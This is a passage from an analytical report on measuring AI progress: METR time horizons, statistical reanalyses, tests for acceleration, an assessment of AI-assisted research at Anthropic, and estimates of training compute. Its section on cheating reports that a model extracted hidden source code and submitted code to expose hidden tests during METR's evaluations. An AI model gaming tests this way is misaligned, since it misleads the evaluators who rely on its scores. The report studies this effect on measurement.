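The mistake led Barry to try other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. He concentrated on Opus 4.6, which was then the model nearest the limit of the suite:

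| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 h |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes (hypothetical) | 9 h |
| The same slope β for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because better results produce a lower 50% horizon. A steep curve implies almost no chance of failing very easy tasks, but Opus 4.6 occasionally fails them. The fitting procedure flattens the curve to accommodate these failures, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without these failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls by a quarter while the 80% horizon almost doubles. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, describes a related problem in the first study.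 Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it had failed every task of two to four hours.

Giving all models the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's standard method, which fits a separate slope for each model. The separate slopes therefore add more noise than information. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate.

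Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Some of the tasks that appear longest probably do so only because METR has overestimated their lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate this effect, Barry added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, but he could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

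The drop on private tasks comes mainly from a handful of published machine-learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Barry attributes the drop to how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Almost all these adjustments lower the newest horizons, and some barely change the older ones, so together they would slow the measured pace a little. But even if they halved the horizon at the end of a two-year trend and left its start unchanged, a doubling time of 89 days would rise only to about 101. Starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2024 changes the doubling time much more.

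The 80% horizon is also ambiguous, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds on 99% of attempts at the easier half of one-hour tasks and 50% of attempts at the harder half. Its average is about 75%, but it would succeed 91% of the time on a task midway in difficulty (in log-odds). One hour is therefore within its 80% horizon for a typical task but beyond it for a task picked at random. METR pools all the attempts, so its figure is closer to the second meaning, which is also more useful for predicting success on a new task.

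### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

The modelling choices above change horizons by a factor of about two, but in June 2026 a choice about scoring changed the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than twenty. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate answers that contained code to reveal the hidden tests.

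| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Because that judgment already draws on the trend, this measurement can hardly count as fresh evidence for it.

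The interval for the second treatment is wide because few tasks are long enough to test such a model. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 suite, and its progress report on work up to February 2026 already described that suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Long tasks are also expensive to time, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Most task lengths in the range that matters most for current models are therefore researchers' guesses.

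On 20 November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite includes tasks estimated to be far longer than those in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about a work week long and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

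These two figures fit the earlier data. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes on the 1.1 suite in January 2026. If GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours 13 months later, the horizon doubled about three and a half times, or once every 3.7 months. This check is rough because it uses only two models and compares results from different suites. Still, the longer tasks do not seem to have revealed a sudden slowdown just beyond the old limit.

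### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve f, the same for all systems:

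log-odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

Each system has its own ability α. The curve f is a spline, a smooth line made of joined pieces. It can rise at different rates but never fall. In METR's version, f is a straight line.

They also fitted a fuller version based on item response theory, which gives every task its own difficulty. The difficulty depends on the task's length through f, with one random deviation added for its family of similar tasks and another for the task itself. This version accounts for the tendency of a system's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If the attempts were independent, as the simpler method assumes, they would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In the data this happens 83% of the time, so eight attempts at a task give much less information than eight independent attempts would.

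The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for AI systems than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They did the same with the common-slope method, which Barry had found to be the best of his alternatives. Both new versions predicted better than that method under all 12 combinations of four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. Much of the gain came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes,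 mostly of GPT-4's generation. For some of these six, the new horizon is outside METR's original confidence interval. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the latest horizons.

It also gives little reason to revise the trend. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α instead of the horizons, choosing a suitable scale and starting point, and the result almost reproduced METR's chart (R² of 0.996). It matched the chart more closely than their own improved horizons did, because METR estimates each system's ability from all its results, on tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on the estimate. METR's chart is therefore best read as a chart of ability with approximate labels in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth it shows, and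 neither METR's method nor theirs uses release dates to estimate ability.

This weakens the claim that human time gives the scale a natural unit. The unit of an ability score is no more natural than a point on the Epoch index. Human time does at least provide a check on the spacing of the scores, and over most of the range from seconds to a day, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. But this can be checked only at lengths for which there are tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay linear beyond 30 hours, and another flat stretch there would make horizons jump without much improvement in ability.

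### Tasks that the suite leaves out

Task length is a useful measure only where it predicts success. According to Nguyen and Fithian, two studies found only a weak relationship between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it. A 2025 study for METR by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng found this in tests of video understanding, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a 2026 paper by Matthias Mertens and others, found it across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

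A weak relationship means a small β, which makes horizons unstable. If a model's success rate on tasks of a certain length rises from 50% to 60%, its horizon doubles with a β of 0.6, as for Opus 4.6. With a β of 0.2, the same improvement multiplies its horizon by more than seven. In a field where the relationship is weak, a steep rise in time horizons could therefore come from a modest gain in success rates.

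METR reports that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but from very different starting levels. Even METR's software tasks are tidier than most software work, because they come with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at similar rates on both. This suggests that testing on tidy tasks overstates the length of task models can complete more than it overstates how fast that length is growing, although even the messier tasks in the suite were scored automatically.

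The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon therefore does not imply that it can do a week's worth of work that depends on judgment.

Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart implies, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart's trend. The shorter horizons are consistent with METR's own warnings about messy work. The claim of slower growth is harder to judge, because METR's trend would produce only about one doubling in four months,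 and a change in which tasks OpenAI's staff gave to AI could hide or exaggerate growth of that size.

### Comparing time horizons with the capability index

The capability index and the time horizon use different tests and different statistical models, so they can serve as a check on each other. Ho and colleagues looked for a relationship between the two among the models that had both. They fitted a line to about 60% of these models, kept the rest for testing, and obtained

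horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on the paper's original scale. Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. The formula is good at placing models within a factor of about two:

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | METR, original suite | METR, suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
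| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min | 60 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min | 101 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min | 214 min |

The formula's estimates are too low for both Claude models, which fits their strength in coding, since METR's tasks are mostly about software.

The formula also converts the yearly rise in units into a doubling time for the horizon. A rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55) = exp(2.03), or about 7.6, so the horizon doubles every 12 × ln 2 / 2.03 = 4.1 months. The paper gives two figures for this doubling time, about 5 months in the main text and about 4 in a footnote that shows the calculation. The footnote's figure is correct for the central estimate. Five months corresponds to the bottom of the confidence interval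 for the rate, 0.45 units a year, and the top of the interval gives 3.4 months.

The rate of 0.55 is based on models from 2023 onward, so it should be compared with METR's doubling time for the same period, which was 4.3 months (131 days) on the 1.1 suite and 5.4 months on the original one. It agrees closely with the newer figure, but Ho and colleagues chose the factor of 3.69 to make capability scores match METR's horizons, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. If horizons had grown half as fast, the factor would have been smaller and the two measures would still have agreed.

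Applying the formula to later models is a better test. GPT-6 Astra scores 167 on the current Epoch index, which corresponds to about 3.36 on the paper's scale. The formula converts this to a horizon of 42 hours, almost exactly the work week in Faisal's account of the METR update. This is only one model with a rounded horizon, and an error of three index points would change the estimate to 26 or 67 hours. Still, the formula came close to the reported horizon even though it dates from November 2025, when the best model in the paper had a horizon of about three hours, less than a tenth as long.

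## Testing whether progress has accelerated

METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is less than half its doubling time for models since 2019, and the capability index rises more slowly when the fit includes early models. Both patterns suggest that progress has sped up. But a short recent trend can also be steep by chance, so researchers have tested for acceleration directly.

### Why a change of pace is hard to establish

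A change of pace is the difference between two slopes, and each slope has to come from only part of the data. Suppose n models come out at even intervals over T years, and their scores scatter around a straight line with standard deviation s. The standard error of the slope, the typical error that chance alone produces, is

SE = √12 × s / (T√n)

Each half of this record has half the models and covers half the time, which makes the standard error of its slope about 2.8 times as large. The difference between the two slopes combines both errors, so its standard error is four times that of the slope for the whole record. If the whole record shows a pace of 15 points a year, plus or minus 2, the change between its halves is uncertain by plus or minus 8. A rise from 11 points a year to 19 would be barely distinguishable from steady progress. With new models arriving at the same rate, the record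 would have to be about two and a half times as long for the change to be known as precisely as the pace is now.

This calculation assumes that the date of the change is known. Usually researchers have to estimate it, by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break τ:

C(t) = a + s₁t before the break
C(t) = a + s₁τ + s₂(t − τ) after it

For each possible date τ, a program fits the starting level a and the slopes s₁ and s₂, then keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. The ratio s₂/s₁ is the estimated acceleration. Because the date is chosen to give the best fit, this method will find some bend in almost any noisy series. A significance test that treats the date as known in advance will therefore overstate the evidence for a bend.

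Jumps cause a different problem. If a new technique adds 5 points to every new model and the pace is the same before and after, a straight line fitted to two years of data with the jump in the middle will be too steep by 3.75 points a year. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a jump either, so the fit may show it as a steeper slope.

### A break in April 2024 and its false-alarm rate

Ho and colleagues fitted a two-piece line to the capabilities of frontier models and found a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year before the break to 0.689 after it, or from about 8 points a year to about 16 on the Epoch index. They counted an acceleration as detected only if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded 2, and this ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold.

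They also tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They simulated models whose capabilities suddenly began to improve 2, 4 or 8 times as fast, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, then gave the method only the resulting scores. With moderate noise, it detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months if all models accelerated. Larger accelerations took almost as long to detect. Noise had a much larger effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

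In simulations with no acceleration, however, the method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that progress has doubled in speed. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, a positive result should raise that chance to only about 40%. It would rise to 64% at the lowest false-positive rate and 32% at the highest. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

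The April 2024 break is better supported than a typical alarm in these simulations, because about a year and a half of data follow it. Ho and colleagues also show that a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. They chose that date because it was just before reasoning models appeared, which makes it the hardest test of the forecast. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

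### How large the 2024 acceleration was

Epoch AI found nearly the same result on its index with more data. The index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40%, with the break in October 2024. In the formula linking the two measures, the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to capability, so both should speed up by the same factor. The gap between 40% and 90%, and the six months between the breaks, give some idea of how imprecise these estimates are.

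The pace before the break is the weaker part of the estimate. Epoch AI extended its index back to December 2021 for this analysis and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The scores Epoch AI published with it show how much depends on them. From GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the best score rose by 16.6 points a year. The table compares this with the pace up to GPT-4 Turbo from four possible starting points, using only the first and last score each time:

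| Starting model | Score | Points a year to April 2024 | Later pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (8 December 2021) | 104.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| GLaM (13 December 2021) | 109.0 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 118.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 1.4 | 12 |

Progress is faster after April 2024 in every row, but the ratio ranges from 1.7 to 12. It varies this much because GPT-4 scored far above the trend, and the best score then barely moved for 13 months. If the earlier period includes the rapid gains of 2022, they raise its average; if it starts with GPT-4, it is almost entirely flat. A fitted line uses all the models and is less erratic, but it also depends on the start date. The evidence that frontier scores rose faster after early 2024 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they rose 90% faster.

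### Comparing eight possible trends

A two-piece line is only one way to model acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trends, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One of them, the "reasoning split", fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, which allows both a jump and a change of slope.

Epoch AI compared the trends by how well they predicted later AI models. It fitted each trend to the early data, measured its errors on models from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data closely but forecasts badly, which is a common problem. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a single observation, or a block of them, changed which trend predicted best.

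It did this for four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and the reasoning split gave the best predictions for them. Reasoning models started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast.

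Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record, and the second kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into a daily series, one by holding the best score flat until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The straight-line version addresses the possibility that progress looks faster only because developers release models more often. Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held under all four. However, all four start from the same scores, so they don't test the benchmarks themselves.

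The reasoning split's one advantage over the other trends is that Epoch AI chose it after it was clear that reasoning models mattered. But the slower models don't show what would have happened without reasoning, because once reasoning models worked, developers had little reason to put their best methods and most of their effort into anything else.

Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasts because a reasoning split implies one speed-up followed by steady progress, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that progress will keep getting faster.

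### Whether the measures share an artefact

Two measures may agree and still share a flaw. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and developers train models on the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain. In 2024 developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best when a program can check those answers. Mathematics and programming meet this condition, and they make up most of the three measures that accelerated.

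This could mean that the acceleration is an artefact of how the tests were built, or that it is real but limited to some kinds of task. METR's horizons are some evidence against the first possibility. Their scale is based on how long tasks take people, so changes in which tests researchers like to write can't easily distort it. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is also unlikely to explain the acceleration, because it hardly affects METR's chart. Neither point is evidence against the second possibility, since METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that a program can score.

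WeirdML is a better test of that, because developers have not focused their training on its unusual format. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. A single straight line predicted the results best, with no sign of acceleration. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily miss a real change. The result is compatible with a narrow acceleration but doesn't establish one.

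Revenue offers a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmark design. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But total revenue can grow faster each year even if no company's growth rate increases. OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. For example, if a company with a tenth of all revenue grows 10-fold every year and the rest grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

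The same thing can happen with capability scores. If two developers each improve at a steady pace and the faster one starts behind, the frontier starts rising faster when that developer takes the lead. So a frontier trend can't show whether any developer's research sped up. To find out, researchers have to track each developer separately.

Records of real work inside AI companies probably have the least in common with benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* contrasts METR's trend with OpenAI's internal task horizon, which grew slowly between June and October 2026. That slow growth is evidence against an acceleration. These records start too late to provide evidence about 2024, but they make it harder to assume that an acceleration on tidy, checkable tasks extends to ordinary work.

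### Anthropic's models since October 2025

In 2026 the question became whether progress had sped up again, this time because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Public data were not enough to answer it. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee pointed out that the measurement was so noisy that the jump could have been a statistical artefact rather than a real acceleration.

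METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it at length. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, counts of code written, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 people. It measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia, which publishes an online dashboard of AI trends, gives the rates before and after that date as about 15 and 29 points a year.

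METR's overall judgment is more cautious than this interval. METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks. METR's staff disagreed with one another about the evidence, and according to Zvi they had not expected a substantial acceleration when they began.

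The result depends on which models the trend includes. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi concedes that, with only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

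When METR added other developers' models, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Globaia gives two interpretations. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, part of its later gain was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low.

Epoch AI's public scores somewhat support the first reading. In October 2025, Anthropic's best model on the index was Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 146.4 points, while GPT-5 Pro had 150.3. A year later Anthropic was at the frontier. But closing a 4-point gap in a year would add only 4 points to the yearly pace, which rose by 14. Catching up therefore seems to explain part of the acceleration, though probably a minor part.

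The pace of the frontier as a whole changed much less. The frontier rose by about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Over the next 15 months it rose by about 19 points a year, from 150 to 174, the score Globaia gives for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. This comparison uses three models and leaves out the unreleased ones that raised METR's estimate. Still, public models alone gave little reason to think that the pace had doubled.

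METR lists other reasons to doubt the estimated acceleration, given in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary. The estimate may be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline, was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

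### How METR judged the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In the accounting model, steady growth in compute adds the same number of points every year, so compute can raise the pace only if it grows faster or if each multiplication of compute starts to add more points. If neither happened, the extra 14 points a year all came from the remainder, b. If compute had supplied half of the original 15 points, the contribution of everything else would have risen from 7.5 points a year to 21.5. Efficiency would then have been improving nearly three times as fast as before, while the overall pace roughly doubled.

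This still leaves many possible causes, including new ideas from human researchers. METR believes AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026 and guesses the share was about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The published evidence for the 80% is much weaker than the evidence for the pace. In informal polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because individual productivity differs from the pace of a whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

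The amount of code written is a less subjective measure, but estimating the pace of progress from it requires more assumptions. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line of new code is equal in quality to the older code (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, doubling research output may not double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and later improvements may be harder to find.

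METR's strongest evidence may be in the parts that outsiders can't read, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should.

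### Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's test is for a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, which is stricter than a doubling of the overall pace. If the pace doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.8, or about 1.7 if the share applies to the logarithm of the factor (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also arrived at about 1.7 from METR's figures. METR's central estimates therefore fall slightly short of Anthropic's standard. However, METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3, so with the same 80% share, AI's contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6.

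This makes the company's estimates easier to reconcile with METR's. According to Zvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That doesn't establish a doubling, but it is consistent with a later estimate of 1.9 that includes newer models. The disagreement is mainly over where the threshold lies for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy.

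The requirement that the acceleration be sustained is the hardest to check with one year of data. Globaia cites an analysis by the publication Scheme, which argues that METR's data fit a one-time jump just as well as they fit a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. If the jump came from a single larger training run, the real speed-up might be only 1.2 to 1.5 times, according to Scheme. In that case, Anthropic's scores should return to near their old slope, starting from a higher level, whereas a feedback loop would make the slope even steeper.

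## Compute records and how they compare with benchmark trends

METR could rule out faster compute growth as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration because it had seen the company's records. Other researchers have to estimate the training compute of most leading models, and errors in those estimates carry over into any attribution of progress based on public data.

### Estimating training compute from outside

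Epoch AI prefers to calculate training compute from a model's size and data, because working from chips and training time usually means guessing the utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips reach). Within the usual range of 30–50%, a wrong guess changes the estimate by a factor of less than two. Other missing details can matter more. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, omits the number format and whether training used the chip's specialised matrix units, and these details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

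Developers of closed models often publish none of this. Epoch AI then sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. The estimate is accurate only if the closed model is about as efficient as those models. If its developer needs half as much compute for the same scores, the estimate will be double the true figure, and the record will not show the developer's advantage. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to leave such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

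The table shows some estimates from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and its other work. The range for GPT-4.5 is calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

| Model | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–5 | Epoch AI's judgment |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1–10 | Anthropic's comments on its cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5–20 | Comparison with smaller Claude models |
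| GPT-4.5 | 9–70 | Number of chips and training time |
| Grok 4 | about 50 | Scaled up from Grok 3 |

In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30–50% utilisation, the lowest and highest estimates of training compute are nearly eight times apart, though chip count, training time and utilisation are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

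Epoch AI used known details of Grok 3's training to estimate that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, which would have cost $490 million. At 30–50% utilisation, this gives 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the 5 × 10²⁶ in the table.

Epoch AI gives each compute estimate one of three confidence ratings. The 90% intervals extend by a factor of 3 in either direction for the best estimates, 10 for the next group and 31 for the most speculative, such as GPT-4's. An efficiency estimate compares two models, so it includes the errors in both compute estimates. If those errors are independent, the ratio between two of the best estimates is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. An efficiency gain of 6× from one pair of models released a year apart could then be anything from 1.3× to 28×.

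### The growth of frontier training compute

Errors of this size matter much less over a long period. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Even if all the newest estimates were three times too high, correcting them would lower the annual growth rate over six years only to 4.2×.

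An earlier Epoch AI analysis of models since 2018 found that training compute grew 4.2× a year, with an 80% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The number of chips grew 1.7× a year, training time 1.5× and the speed of each chip 1.4×. These multiply to less than 4.2 because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model. The result barely changed when Epoch AI used the top 5 or 15 models instead of the top 10, or moved the starting year.

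The most recent part of the record is the weakest. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known. At a growth rate of 5× a year, the largest runs would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Runs of that size may well have taken place, but the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published enough to confirm it.

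These gaps can also bias estimates of how much progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that leaving out closed models usually makes efficiency gains look too small. This would make sense if the companies with the best methods are also the most secretive.

### What the usual figure leaves out

Even a perfect record of final training runs would miss much of the compute behind a model. If the missing share stays constant, it cancels out when researchers compare two years and doesn't affect the estimated annual efficiency gain. But if the final run falls from half of a model's total compute to a quarter, the estimate will be too high. For example, if the final run needed to reach some capability shrinks from 100 units to 33, total compute falls only from 200 units to about 133. Researchers using the record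 would estimate a 3× efficiency gain, when the true gain is 1.5×.

The largest omission is experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares companies' research and development spending on compute with the estimated cost of training their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest included experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs' shares may be larger in FLOP than in dollars, because chips sit idle more often during research than in a final run.

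If experiments take a growing share of compute, leaving them out makes efficiency look better. One year's figures per company aren't enough to tell whether that share is growing. Whether to count experiments also depends on the question. They matter less for catch-up progress than for the compute needed to advance the frontier, because a competitor that already knows which methods work doesn't have to repeat them. Epoch AI has begun to estimate total compute use at five leading developers, including research and inference (running finished models), in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

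Synthetic data and distillation usually make training look more efficient than it is, because the compute used for the larger model goes uncounted. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of its training compute, an apparent efficiency gain of more than 30×. But DistilBERT required BERT, and the two together took 103% of BERT's compute. If BERT's compute were divided equally among ten such small models, each model's total would be 13% of BERT's compute, a gain of less than 8×.

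Ho thinks distillation matters less for frontier models because it needs a stronger model to learn from. He still sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Distillation probably matters more for companies that are catching up. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

Leaving reinforcement learning out of compute records used to make little difference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most developers once spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Reasoning models changed this in late 2024. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting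 from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months. A record that left it out would then show half the true total and make efficiency look twice as good.

Estimating reinforcement learning compute from chip time can cause the opposite error, an overcount. The model spends much of this stage generating answers, which uses the chips less fully than pre-training does. Assuming the usual utilisation therefore overstates the number of operations and makes efficiency look worse.

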